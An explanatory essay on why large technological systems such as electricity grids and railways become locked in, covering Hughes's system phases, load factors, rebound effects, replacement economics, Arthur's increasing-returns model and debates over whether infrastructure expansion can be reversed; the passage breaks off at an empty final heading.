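# Lock-in of large technological systems: can expanding infrastructure be reversed?

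## What large technological systems are and how they become locked in

A large technological system is a capital-intensive network of equipment, firms, rules and users that function together, such as a power grid, railway, telephone network, motorway network or sewer system. These systems take decades and very large sums to build, and most people who rely on them have never lived without them. Historians and economists often attribute the difficulty of changing them to lock-in, in which a technology persists even if an alternative would be better, because leaving it would cost too much or require too many people to switch at the same time. Some writers go further and argue that nobody can undo the expansion of such systems.

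Much of the vocabulary comes from the American historian Thomas Hughes, whose *Networks of Power* (1983) follows the spread of electricity in Western societies between 1880 and 1930. A light bulb needs a generator, a cable, a company to run them and a bank to lend to the company. Hughes studied all of these together, unlike histories that treated each machine as a separate invention.

### Five attributes

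Scholars have never settled on one definition of these systems. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) instead list the attributes of what they call "large technical systems". These systems are sociotechnical, which means they combine hardware with social arrangements. An electricity system, for example, includes coal mines, power plants and pylons, but also regulators, lenders, engineering schools and households. The systems are large, both in the territory they cover and in the billions or trillions of dollars they absorb. They are coordinated, often from a centre, to perform some task. They are also varied. Some deliver water, while others carry away sewage or transmit messages, and two systems that do the same job can differ a good deal in form and governance. Mature systems are also obdurate, meaning they resist change.

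Large technological systems are hard to change in large part because they are social as well as technical. Closing a power station is an engineering job of roughly known size, but the contracts, training courses, regulations and habits that developed around power stations of that kind remain after it closes. Hughes thought that if people changed only a system's technical parts, those parts "may snap back into their earlier shape" (quoted in Shields, 2007, *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*).

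### How electricity supply grew

Hughes described a rough sequence of phases: invention, technology transfer, growth, momentum and style. He acknowledged that the phases overlap and do not always come in that order.

In the case of electricity, invention involved more than the lamp. Thomas Edison's first New York power station, which opened in 1882, turned only 2.5 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, according to Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. To make even that useful, Edison and his associates had to set up factories for lamps, generators and cables and find people to finance them. Hughes calls this kind of person a system builder, someone who assembles the machines, organisations, money and legal permissions a system needs and gets them to work together. Technology transfer came next, as Edison's system spread to countries with different laws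 and customers.

The system builder of the growth phase was Samuel Insull, an Englishman who came to the United States in 1881 as Edison's secretary. In 1892 he took over a small utility in Chicago, which had some twenty competing suppliers, and by 1907 he had consolidated them into a virtual monopoly. Hughes tells the story in *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his *American Genesis* (1989). Each step required another of a different kind. Steam turbines produced far more power in one place than the engines they replaced, so Insull needed a wider area to sell it in. Serving that area required a bigger franchise from the city and then, because city rules stopped at the city limits, regulation by the state of Illinois. A large, well-managed company could borrow at lower interest, which made the electricity cheaper.

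As systems grew, they also developed what Hughes called reverse salients, a military term for sections of an advancing front that have fallen behind the rest. In a technological system, a reverse salient is a lagging component that holds back the whole. When engineers raised the voltage of transmission lines, for instance, power began to leak between the wires, and three engineers at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell worked independently to solve the problem. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how iron hulls and electric motors improved ships but disturbed the magnetic compass, just as longer-range guns made accurate bearings more important. Inventors responded with the gyrocompass. An improvement in one place creates a problem in another, which attracts money and talent, and the solution usually strengthens the existing system. If no one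 finds a solution, the lagging component can create an opening for a rival system.

### Load factor and the reward for size

The least obvious reason for growth is the load factor, which is the average amount of electricity a plant supplies as a share of the most it could supply. Utilities in Insull's day could not store electricity economically, so they had to own enough equipment to meet peak demand on a cold December evening. Much of that equipment sat idle for the rest of the day, but the utilities still had to pay interest on it.

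Suppose a power plant can deliver 1,000 kilowatts, costs $240 a day in interest and other fixed charges, and uses one cent's worth of fuel for each kilowatt-hour. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. At first the plant supplies power only for evening lighting.

| Customers | Kilowatt-hours a day | Load factor | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour | Total cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
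| Lighting: 1,000 kW for 6 evening hours | 6,000 | 25% | 4.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Add factories: 1,000 kW for 6 daytime hours | 12,000 | 50% | 2.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Add a chemical works: 500 kW for 12 night hours | 18,000 | 75% | 1.3 cents | 2.3 cents |

The plant is the same size in all three rows. If the company had signed up more evening lighting instead of factories, it would have needed a second plant, and the cost would have stayed at five cents. A utility therefore benefits from a mixture of customers who want power at different hours, which it is more likely to find in a large territory than in a small one. The company can even offer the chemical works a low rate. At two cents, the works covers its own fuel and contributes $60 a day towards the fixed charges, which lowers everyone else's cost from 3 cents to 2.5.

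Insull pursued such customers by offering favourable rates for off-peak use and, in 1909, opening an "Electric Shop" to sell appliances. According to PBS, he also won the contract to power Chicago's streetcars, whose owners could not raise money of their own, and used it to finance the large Fisk Street generating station of 1903. Hughes considered this search for varied customers a major and neglected cause of the growth of technological systems, which critics tended to attribute to greed and the drive for monopoly. The arithmetic partly supports him, since the savings arise whatever the owner's motives. But they also benefit a monopolist, and a company can make them without passing them on to customers.

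Hirsh and Sovacool estimate that the residential price of electricity in the United States fell from about 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 money. Better load factors explain only part of the fall, because turbines also grew from 5 megawatts in Insull's 1905 installation to 1,300 megawatts by 1972 and wasted less fuel. Cheaper power increased consumption, which rose by an average of 7 percent a year from 1920 to 1973. The savings from better load factors can also be lost, because if the factories and chemical works leave, the lighting customers again have to pay for the whole plant.

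### Momentum and style

By the 1920s American electricity supply had reached the phase that Hughes called momentum, the tendency of a mature system to go on growing in its established direction. He borrowed the word from physics, comparing a system's machines and structures to mass, its rate of growth to velocity, and its goals to direction. Organisations with a stake in the system add to its momentum. Investment bankers earned fees from utilities, manufacturers sold them turbines, universities started degrees in electrical engineering, and customers liked the falling prices. Regulation also helped, as Insull had expected. He had argued for government oversight as early as 1898 because he thought it would make his industry look legitimate and lower the cost of borrowing, and he was right.

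It is less clear how much momentum explains. Hughes first used the idea in 1969, about the German chemical firm Farben, which in 1933 contracted with the Nazi government to make petrol from coal. He argued that the technology, which the firm had spent years working on, "hung heavily upon the corporation" and contributed to the decision. Shields notes that this reads as if some autonomous power were driving the company, and that Hughes later backed away from it, insisting that systems never become autonomous and that momentum can be resisted. In a 1994 essay Hughes still declined to define momentum formally and worked from examples. This makes the concept hard to test, because if a system stops growing, one can always say it had less momentum than people thought. The concept is probably best used as a list of places to look for resistance to change.

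The last of Hughes's phases, style, covers the differences that geography, law and culture produce between systems doing the same job. In the early twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, while Chicago had a single system with a few large stations. Hughes attributed London's fragmentation to Parliament rather than to any fault in British engineering. Since 1882, its laws had protected the power of parishes and other local authorities to regulate or acquire their electricity supply, which confined companies to medieval boundaries. London's electricity was expensive as a result, and *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of the 1983 book, adds that the city's industrial development suffered. The comparison weakens any claim that efficiency alone forces these systems to expand, since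 politics kept London's utilities from expanding for decades.

### What happens after maturity

Hughes's sequence stops with a system at full strength. Sovacool and colleagues add three later phases.

In reconfiguration, a system adapts and mostly the same people stay in charge. They may link it with neighbouring systems, as when national grids join up, or reposition it in response to new rules and competitors. They may also drop customers. Once British electricity, gas and telephone networks had grown large enough in the late twentieth century, their operators could concentrate on lucrative business users and gradually withdraw from poorer or more remote areas, sometimes through high deposits or prepayment meters that led people to disconnect themselves. Expansion can therefore make it easier for a company to abandon some users, even as users become more dependent on it.

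Contestation begins when someone challenges control of the system. The challenge can build slowly, which Sovacool and colleagues call drift. South Africa's state electricity monopoly, Eskom, has faced independent producers since 2008, many of them wind and solar, and has responded by delaying contracts to buy their power. The challenge can also come suddenly, in a crisis. After a broken rail caused a fatal accident at Hatfield in England in October 2000, inspectors found thousands of cracked sites, and within weeks 850 places on the network had speed restrictions. The whole railway then underwent a financial and institutional overhaul.

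American electricity went through something similar in the 1970s. Hirsh and Sovacool describe how the largest and hottest power plants proved unreliable, so utilities could no longer lower prices by building them, just as the 1973 energy crisis raised the cost of fuel. A 1978 federal law then encouraged small plants owned by outsiders, and the utilities lost their monopoly on production. Growth in consumption slowed to about 2.4 percent a year between 1973 and 2003. Hirsh and Sovacool call this a reversal of almost a century of momentum. That fairly describes the change in who held control, but the grid remained in use and Americans used more electricity in 2003 than in 1973.

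The final phase is stagnation and decline, which Sovacool and colleagues measure by an actual loss of service or a shrinking of the area served. French railways carried more than 70 percent of the country's land freight in the 1920s and less than 40 percent by the 1970s, as lorries took over and lines closed. The researchers conclude that established systems "rarely undergo full decline or displacement" and that most shocks push them back into reconfiguration. This is a judgement based on cases they chose to illustrate their phases, not a measured rate, and they ask others to test it.

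### Lock-in and the three degrees of reversal

Path dependence, one of several easily confused terms for this resistance, means that present options depend on the order of past choices, including small or accidental ones. The essay *Momentum*, which introduces Hughes's theory to general readers, gives the example of the American car. Once cities had built distant suburbs and dismantled public transport, the dense neighbourhoods that buses and trolleys had served no longer existed. The essay defines path dependence more strongly, to mean that there is no way back to the rejected alternative. That definition rules out reversal from the start, so the looser one is more useful for finding out whether reversal happens.

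A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered, such as the price of the concrete in a dam. A stranded asset is equipment retired before it has earned back its cost. If a utility closes an $800 million power station after earning back $300 million, someone has to bear the remaining $500 million.

Lock-in can result from any of these, and also from deliberate effort. Sovacool and colleagues stress that systems persist partly because people who benefit from them keep spending resources to protect them, as Eskom did with its contracts. Opponents can try to counter these efforts, which they could not do if inertia were purely mechanical.

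Whether lock-in is ever reversed depends on what counts as reversal, which has three degrees. In replacement, part of the system changes but the service continues, as when a town's bus company swaps its diesel buses for electric ones. In shrinkage, the network serves fewer places or people, as when the company drops the route to an outlying village. In ending, the service itself stops, as when the company closes and no other takes over.

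Lock-in may seem never to break or to break all the time, depending on whether one looks for endings or for replacement and shrinkage. Societies seldom give up electricity or telephones, but they do close power stations and abandon railway lines. How reversible a system seems also depends on how broadly one describes the service. If a town's bus company closes and everyone buys a car, bus travel there has ended, but people still travel by car.

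## The argument that expansion cannot be undone

Some writers hold that once large technological systems pass a certain size, they can only grow. The idea is older than the digital networks to which it is now most often applied. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul stated as a law that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible. He argued that each invention leads to others, often in unrelated fields, so the process neither stops nor reverses unless the whole society collapses. In *The Technological System* (1980, first published in French in 1977), he went further and argued that technology had been the main force shaping society and now "has become a system".

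In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) ask why societies find it so hard to cut back on digital technology. The three Grenoble researchers favour degrowth, a planned reduction in production and consumption to lighten the burden on the environment. They attribute the difficulty to a ratchet effect, a process that moves easily one way and resists moving back. They argue that a society cannot turn back once its infrastructure has reached a certain stage, because the cost of dismantling "is (perceived as) much too high compared to the benefits". They draw on the Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich, the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter and the French historian of architecture Fanny Lopez, whose book *À bout de flux* (2022) deals with electrical and digital networks.

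These authors' claims fit together as an argument in four steps, though none of the authors numbers them. A case could count against each step.

1. The people who build and run a large system gain more by extending it than by keeping it at its present size. Owners who stopped growing and did better for it would be a counterexample.
2. The system's efficiency draws in users until they can no longer do without it. Users who left without serious loss would be a counterexample.
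3. Decision-makers then judge that dismantling the system would cost more than it would bring. An official appraisal that favoured removal would count against this.
4. Those with the power to dismantle the system therefore never do so. One deliberate dismantling is enough to refute this.

The claim that expansion can never be undone is easy to refute. Defenders can weaken "never" to "hardly ever", but that can only be checked by counting cases. The argument also depends on what a decision-maker has to dismantle. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich wrote that an industrial society can switch from one kind of output to another but cannot accept limits on output as such. A country that replaces coal with gas is therefore consistent with his view, and only shrinking or ending output would prove him wrong.

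### Why builders expand

Insull's search for off-peak customers in Chicago illustrates the claim that builders gain by growing. Illich and Lopez make the claim far more general. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich writes that the industrial system is "organized for indefinite expansion" and keeps creating new needs that soon become necessities. Lopez includes a mechanism that favours growth among the defining features of a large technical system, alongside large scale, heavy energy use and central management by experts. Her version is hard to test because a railway that stops growing no longer fits the definition, so no railway can count against the claim.

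She is more persuasive about how established operators handle rivals. CIRA's *Énergie* (2022), a brochure from an anarchist archive in Lausanne, reprints part of the conclusion of her book. There she argues that the large distribution companies have mostly absorbed microgrids, small local networks that can generate and share their own electricity, and treat the local generators as a reserve for balancing the main network. Growth in computing and growth in the electrical system also create demand for each other. A notice about her work from Bétonsalon, a Paris art centre, summarises her point that computers need ever more electrical infrastructure and that the electrical system increasingly needs computers to function.

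Hughes disagreed with the idea that technology drags a helpless society behind it. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, he gave the example of Britain, which had long protected its local councils from large power systems. The interviewer sums up his view as technology being "quite tamable". The example shows that builders who stand to gain from expansion can fail to get it. But the councils were refusing something that did not yet exist, and Britain went on to build a national grid, so their success is little evidence of whether a society can remove a grid it already relies on. Hughes also said in the interview that technology has "tremendous momentum" and makes few radical swerves, so he opposed the irreversibility argument less completely than the word "tamable" suggests.

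The British utilities that withdrew from poorer and more remote customers are a better counterexample. Expansion was profitable while each new customer lowered the average cost, and stopped being profitable when the next customer was expensive to serve. So the claim that builders gain by expanding holds only under certain conditions, which can end.

### How efficiency can increase consumption

Making a system more efficient can increase its total use of resources and so make it harder to shrink. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. The engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheaper, so factories used it for many more purposes. Economists call any increase in use that follows from an efficiency gain a rebound effect, and reserve the name Jevons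 paradox for cases in which the increase is large enough to raise total consumption.

Suppose a sports club lights its pitch for 100 hours a month, using 100 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, an hour of light costs 20 cents. The club then installs lamps that need half as much electricity, so an hour of light costs 10 cents. The club's electricity use now depends on how strongly its members respond to the lower price. Economists measure that response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. The figures below are invented.

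| Elasticity | Hours of light | Kilowatt-hours used | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 41% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 183% |

If efficiency rises by a factor *k* and the elasticity stays constant at *e*, hours of light rise by a factor of *k* to the power *e*, and electricity use changes by a factor of *k* to the power (*e* − 1). Electricity use therefore grows only if the elasticity is above 1. Below that, the club loses part of its saving but still uses less electricity.

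Consumption rises only under several conditions. Energy must be a large part of what the service costs. If electricity accounts for only a tenth of the price of an evening's football, halving the electricity used lowers that price by 5 percent, and few people will notice. People must also want more of the service than they can afford, and the supplier must pass the saving on. Governments can take the saving back through taxes. Hughes mentions in the American Heritage interview that European countries in the 1950s taxed cars by engine size and had expensive petrol, and that Europeans drove smaller cars than Americans.

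Girard and colleagues apply the rebound effect to society as a whole, arguing that digital tools make organisations more efficient and that society uses the gains to become larger and more complicated. They cite a 2018 French report in which the digital sector's energy use grows by 9 percent a year and data traffic by 25 percent. These figures imply that the energy needed per unit of data fell by about 13 percent a year while total energy use still rose. A strong rebound would produce this pattern, but so would people wanting more video and online services for other reasons while engineers improved the equipment.

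The rebound effect can explain why a system grows, but not why it would stay large when prices rise. If the price of light doubles again, the club's members go back to 100 hours. A ratchet requires a change, made while light is cheap, that does not reverse when the price rises. Perhaps the club has started three evening leagues and let a developer build on its second pitch. Girard and colleagues cite the American economist James Duesenberry for the point that people find it hard to reduce their consumption once it has reached a given level, because of the habits and commitments they have formed.

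### How users come to depend on the system

Illich called the most complete kind of dependence "radical monopoly". An ordinary monopoly gives one company control of a market. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink in Nicaragua, thirsty people could still drink water. A monopoly becomes radical when one type of product takes exclusive control of a need, so that people can no longer meet it by their own efforts. Illich's main example is the car. He wrote that cars, whatever their make, had all but ruled out getting around Los Angeles on foot or by bicycle. Cars also "create distance", because roads and car parks push homes and shops apart, and people then need cars to travel between them.

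In this argument, lock-in results from gains in efficiency. One car in a walkable city saves its owner time without making pedestrians worse off. When most people have cars, planners build for driving and local shops close. Each driver's decision may be sensible, but together these decisions take away the option of walking from people who prefer it, although nobody voted for that.

Girard and colleagues call their version the social ratchet and apply it to digital technology. People are attached to their smartphones because news, work, banking and family all reach them through one device. They also depend on them, because in Western societies it is becoming almost impossible to deal with the state or take part in social life without digital tools. The paper calls this a "hyper-radical monopoly". How accurate that is must vary by country and by office, depending on whether people can still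 file a tax return on paper or speak to a clerk. Girard and colleagues do not compare countries. Their evidence is a literature review, and its systematic part excluded articles that accepted economic growth as their framework, so they were unlikely to find many authors who thought the dependence exaggerated.

In the extract that CIRA reprinted, Lopez compares modern electricity grids with the 1934 network in the Spanish city of Gijón. During a workers' uprising there that year, electricians took over the power supply and laid cables within hours to divert it. They could do this because strong unions had the skills and the network consisted of small linked sections. Nothing similar would be technically possible today, she argues, because modern grids are so large that disconnecting any part of them has become too complicated. This dependence is more physical than habit, because a town that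 wanted to leave the grid would have no generators, controls or staff of its own.

However, users can depend on a service without depending on the particular equipment that supplies it. People who need to get to work can take a train in some cities, and households that need light can likewise get it from different equipment. Illich would reply that the train is also an industrial product, so commuters have moved from one dependence to another. He is right by his own definition, but that definition matters less to a government that wants to close one system and can offer people another.

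### Why dismantling looks like a bad bargain

Lopez, quoted by Girard and colleagues, writes that the "disabling efficiency" of the expanding machine "delegitimizes any will for deconstruction". Because the system works well day to day, proposals to dismantle it sound irresponsible before anyone has discussed the details. The economics of this judgement involve increasing returns (the tendency of a technology to become more useful or cheaper as more people adopt it) and the treatment of money already spent. Girard and colleagues also rely on a longer historical argument from Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies*.

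According to Tainter, societies respond to floods, invasions or shortages by adding officials, specialists, rules and equipment. These additions usually work, which is why societies keep making them, but each one takes energy and labour to maintain. The early additions solve the worst problems with little effort and later ones bring less for the same effort, a pattern economists call diminishing marginal returns. Girard and colleagues see the same pattern in copper mining, where miners took the richest ores first and now use more energy per tonne of metal. A society that has used up its reserves to maintain its complexity can no longer absorb a drought or a war. It may then collapse, which Tainter defines as a rapid and decisive loss of socio-political complexity.

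An example with invented figures illustrates how the theory applies to dismantling. Suppose a kingdom employs dyke wardens to protect its harvest. The first hundred wardens save 1,000 tonnes of grain a year, the second hundred save another 300, and the third hundred another 80. Each hundred eats 100 tonnes a year.

If the ruler dismissed all 300, the kingdom would lose 1,380 tonnes of harvest and save only 300 tonnes of wages. If the ruler dismissed only the third hundred, it would lose 80 tonnes and save 100. Diminishing returns therefore weaken the claim that dismantling must appear to lose more than it saves, at least for partial dismantling, and weaken it more as the system grows. Critics and defenders of large systems both tend to argue about whether to keep the whole system, which overlooks the option of trimming it. Tainter explains rulers' failure to trim by the commitments that earlier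 growth has created and by the wish of elites to keep their legitimacy. For example, the families behind the outermost dyke will not accept that their fields are the marginal ones.

Girard and colleagues are careful about the theory's limits, acknowledging that Tainter studied societies much smaller than the present world economy, that innovation can postpone diminishing returns, and that they have examined only the digital sector. They are less careful about one of the three outcomes Tainter describes. Besides collapsing or voluntarily simplifying, a society can find new resources to support more complexity. They consider this unlikely because humanity has already crossed six of the nine planetary boundaries, limits that environmental scientists have proposed for safe use of the Earth. Crossing a boundary shows that growth does damage, but not that a society will fail to find the energy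 to continue growing for some time.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a benefit. Historians can establish that a ministry judged a removal too costly, but whether it judged correctly depends on what it counted, how far ahead it looked and whose losses it included. Illich rejected the usual measures altogether, writing that people get better transport only if one accepts the experts' idea of what "better" means. An official who values the time drivers save, but not the ability to walk to a shop, will favour the motorway.

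Someone who thinks well of the grid can accept the facts in all four steps and see no problem. Electricity companies expanded, and people came to rely on them and keep the network because it is worth more than it costs. Lock-in requires a better alternative, and the four steps alone cannot establish that one exists. The phrase "perceived as" in Girard and colleagues' definition therefore matters a great deal, because they believe decision-makers undervalue what people would gain from less digital technology. They may be right, but the case for this view has to rest on evidence about those gains, which a finding that nobody dismantles anything would not provide.

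The people who make these judgements sometimes change their minds. In *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014) argue that deliberate attempts to end an established technology succeed only after the people involved have come to see the problem differently. Incandescent light bulbs, for instance, had always wasted most of their electricity as heat. They became a target in the European Union once campaigners, politicians and manufacturers had agreed to treat that waste as a problem to fix.

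### Whether anyone in power chooses it

Illich thought it absurd to expect politicians who had promised everyone more goods to prepare for the day when voters chose limits. Girard and colleagues develop this idea into a political ratchet. People who hand decisions over to leaders expect comfort in return, and a leader who takes some of it away loses legitimacy at once, while the benefits of doing so arrive much later, if at all. Girard and colleagues add that digital technology widens the gap between an elite that understands the system and a population that only uses it, until ordinary people have no influence on politics.

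These two explanations are hard to reconcile. If leaders keep infrastructure because the public would otherwise remove them from office, the public has considerable influence and could also reward leaders for removing a system it no longer wanted. If the public has no influence, leaders need not fear its anger over lost comfort. The first explanation is more plausible for elected governments, and it allows for reversal under the right conditions.

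Organisations deliberately abandon established systems "more often than one would expect", according to Stegmaier and colleagues, who mention the Apollo programme, the Space Shuttle and Siemens's withdrawal from building nuclear plants in 2011. Their main case is the European Union's ban on incandescent bulbs. The European Commission brought household lamps under an existing law on the energy performance of products, commissioned technical studies and discussed several scenarios with member states. Some people worried that the newer lamps would harm those with light-sensitive conditions, so the Commission asked a scientific committee, which found the concerns mostly ungrounded. The ban began in 2009 with 100-watt bulbs and extended in steps to weaker ones until September 2012.

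Stegmaier and colleagues call this an exceptional case, because it was cheap to carry out and met little resistance. The European lamp manufacturers' federation had considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed. Citizens mobilised against the ban mainly after the decision, with petitions in 2009 and 2010 and a documentary film. The energy-saving fluorescent lamps that served as replacements contain mercury, and governments soon had to plan for their removal too. Above all, the ban changed which lamps people used but left the electricity system as it was. The case refutes the claim that decision-makers never remove an established technology, but not Illich's claim that they never accept limits, since nobody had to go without light.

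The later collection *Technologies in Decline* (2023), edited by Koretsky, Stegmaier and others, is similarly cautious. It points to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments banned the refrigerator chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but describes efforts to remove technologies as modest compared with efforts to promote new ones. It also argues that decline is "not just the reverse of innovation". Decline threatens both powerful companies and poorer communities whose living depends on the old system, and someone has to look after what remains. Governments have banned the insecticide DDT in farming but still allow it for controlling disease-carrying insects, and nuclear waste needs attention long after the reactors have shut down.

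The editors also describe decline as "neither a linear nor an irreversible process". Companies with an interest in an abandoned technology may push it back onto the market, or public opinion may shift in its favour, as has happened with coal power and nuclear energy. A government's decision to dismantle a system may therefore not last.

How often those in power choose to dismantle anything remains uncertain. Stegmaier and colleagues looked for systems that had ended, Girard and colleagues looked for obstacles to ending them, and both groups found what they were looking for. Neither group measured what share of systems of a given kind had ended.

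Tainter's own history contains a counterexample. Girard and colleagues recount that the Byzantine Empire survived a crisis because its rulers chose to simplify it. They abandoned long-established traditions of government and society and cut costs, and the empire recovered. The simplification was not permanent, because the recovery eventually allowed the empire to expand again.

### Ways out that these authors propose

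Lopez and the Grenoble researchers argue for reversal, so they must think it is possible. Girard and colleagues say explicitly that the ratchets can be overcome. Lopez treats infrastructure as contingent, meaning that it could have turned out differently, and therefore as open to change. Ageing equipment forces a decision that new equipment does not, and Lopez (2019) had already asked, in *L'effondrement des grandes infrastructures*, whether the vast stock of ageing and obsolete infrastructure might be an opportunity to transform it.

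Her plan for electricity, in the extract that CIRA reprinted, would reverse the present hierarchy, in which the national grid is the main system and local generation tops it up. Local networks would become the main system wherever they had enough sun, wind or water, and the national grid would be a safety net for other places. Hospitals and other essential services would keep a constant supply, while leisure facilities, luxury uses and some data centres would run only when renewable power was available. France would close its nuclear plants but keep durable equipment such as some of the hydroelectric dams. She calls this a hypothesis and does not estimate its cost. The plan would replace some parts of the system and shrink others, but a public national grid would remain at its centre.

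Girard and colleagues prefer to start with associations and local communities because they think the whole system is beyond anyone's control. They list existing projects, such as StreetNet, a long-range Wi-Fi network that Cuban residents built in response to their government's restrictions on the internet, and a similar community network in Detroit. These projects show that people can build small networks, but none of them involved closing a large one. Lopez has doubts about retreating to the local scale. She observes that in one scenario for the Paris region after a collapse of supply chains, small self-sufficient communities become possible only because half the population has died. She asks how a society of 70 million people would organise itself in this way.

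The most practical proposal comes from Emmanuel Bonnet, Diego Landivar and Alexandre Monnin, who argue in *Héritage et fermeture* (2021) that closing something down is a skilled project with its own methods and budget. Monnin describes the problem as one of timing, because societies must plan to close, within a few decades at most, systems that people depend on now. The group proposes a protocol for renunciation, which Girard and colleagues outline. The people affected first map their attachments, meaning both what they care about and what they rely on for a living. They then decide together which to give up, and design other ways to meet the needs that the old system met.

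For example, in a mountain town that depends on a ski lift and is running out of snow, the map of who relies on the lift would include the instructors and the hotels, but also the school that stays open because the instructors' children attend it. If the town just switched off the lift, it would discover the school's dependence too late. The method addresses users' reliance on the system directly, instead of treating it as a reason to keep the lift running.

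The protocol also responds to an imbalance that Girard and colleagues take from the American computer scientist Bill Tomlinson. People adopting a technology do not yet know all the benefits it will bring, whereas people giving one up know exactly what they will lose but find the gains hard to picture. A group that has worked out how it would live without the system can compare life with and without it, knowing something about both. Girard and colleagues name no community that has completed such a protocol, and they leave the methods for digital technology to future research.

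## Why dismantling looks too costly

The irreversibility argument depends on decision-makers repeatedly judging that the costs of removing a system would exceed the benefits. Often they are right. An existing system has a large advantage over any rival because its construction is already paid for, so its owner needs money only to run it, while a rival needs money for both construction and operation.

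### The replacement rule

Economists reason that an old system is worth keeping as long as running it costs less than building and running its replacement. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) describes a firm that keeps using an inferior technology for this reason. The firm makes more money by keeping the old technology than by switching, even though it may look trapped.

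Suppose a city burns its rubbish in an old incinerator that costs $60 million a year to run. A new treatment plant would cost $500 million to build and $30 million a year to run, and would last 20 years. Demolishing the incinerator would cost the city another $100 million. These figures are invented.

To compare a single payment with yearly ones, the city can convert it into yearly loan instalments. If the city borrows at an interest rate *r* and repays in *n* equal yearly instalments, each instalment is the loan multiplied by *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). At 5 percent over 20 years, that factor is 0.0802. Borrowing $600 million for construction and demolition therefore costs about $48 million a year, and running the new plant brings the total to $78 million, so the city keeps the incinerator.

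The city keeps the incinerator only because it is already there, even though nobody would build it today. If the city had neither plant and each cost $500 million to build, the incinerator would cost $100 million a year and the new plant $70 million.

The result depends on what the city includes. The table changes one thing at a time, in millions of dollars a year.

| What the city includes | Keep the incinerator | Replace it |
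|---|---|---|
| Running costs, construction and demolition | 60 | 78 |
| The same, plus $25 million a year of harm from smoke | 85 | 78 |
| The same as the first row, plus a $300 million furnace that is now due | 84 | 78 |
| The same as the first row, plus demolition of the incinerator in 20 years | 63 | 78 |

In the second row, the smoke makes people ill, and the city counts their medical bills and lost working days. The neighbours already bore these costs, but the incinerator's budget left them out. A tax on the smoke would affect the decision in the same way, which is the purpose of a carbon price on coal power.

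In the third row, the furnace has worn out and the incinerator needs a new one to keep running. This is a renewal point, which an expiring licence can also create, as it does for American dams. The old system briefly loses its advantage because it also needs new investment. If the city buys the furnace, that money becomes a sunk cost, and the following year the comparison is again 60 against 78. A city that misses the renewal point may wait another 20 years for the next.

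The last row corrects a common overstatement of the cost of demolition. The incinerator will have to be demolished eventually, so replacing it now only brings that cost forward. Paying $100 million in 20 years is equivalent to paying about $38 million today, because $38 million invested at 5 percent grows to $100 million in that time. Demolishing now therefore costs the city an extra $62 million, not $100 million. This correction is too small to change the decision by itself, but it lowers the yearly harm needed to justify replacement from $18 million to $15 million.

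### Why one user cannot leave alone

The city owns its incinerator and can decide alone, but a telephone network has thousands of users, and the best choice for each depends on what the others do. The economist Brian Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), illustrates this kind of choice with an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers join it. After that, paying a few of them to drive on the other side would achieve nothing, even if that side were better for everyone.

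Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of user, one that naturally prefers A and one that prefers B. Users arrive in random order. A user's payoff from a technology is their natural liking for it plus a bonus for each earlier adopter, which represents increasing returns. Suppose a user likes B better than A by 6 points, and each earlier adopter adds half a point. That user will still choose A if A is more than 12 adopters ahead. Once the lead is that large, both types choose A and every new arrival widens it. If enough people arrive, one technology is certain to take the whole market, but someone who knows everything except the order of arrival cannot predict which.

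The winning technology may be the worse of the two. In one of Arthur's examples, which Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce, the first user gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster as people adopt it. The figures below assume that every ten users add 1 to the payoff from A and 3 to the payoff from B, and that everyone using a technology gets its current payoff, as people on a network would.

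| Number of users | Payoff to each if they all use A | Payoff to each if they all use B |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

If each person considers only today's benefit, the first chooses A, and so does everyone after that. With a hundred users on A, each gets 20, although each would get 34 if all of them used B. Anyone who switches alone gets about 4. A group of 54 would gain by switching together even if nobody followed, since each would then get slightly more than 20, but they would have to agree to switch and trust one another to do it. Railways face a similar problem with gauge, the distance between the rails. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use it, so a company that changed alone would cut itself off from its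 neighbours' trains.

Small incentives fail here. A subsidy of 5 for moving to B would persuade nobody, because 4 plus 5 is still far below 20. A subsidy of 17 would persuade the first person, and once 41 people had moved, the others would follow without a subsidy, because A becomes less useful as its users leave. Arthur likewise concludes that when governments try to keep a balance between road and rail, a small subsidy will not revive the losing side and a large one may drive out the winner.

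Arthur's model fits some parts of a large system better than others. He notes that some technologies become more expensive as they spread. Hydroelectric power is one, because engineers use the best dam sites first. For this reason, he expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market. The lock-in he describes is therefore more likely in the network that connects everyone than in any one type of power station.

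### What happens to the users who remain

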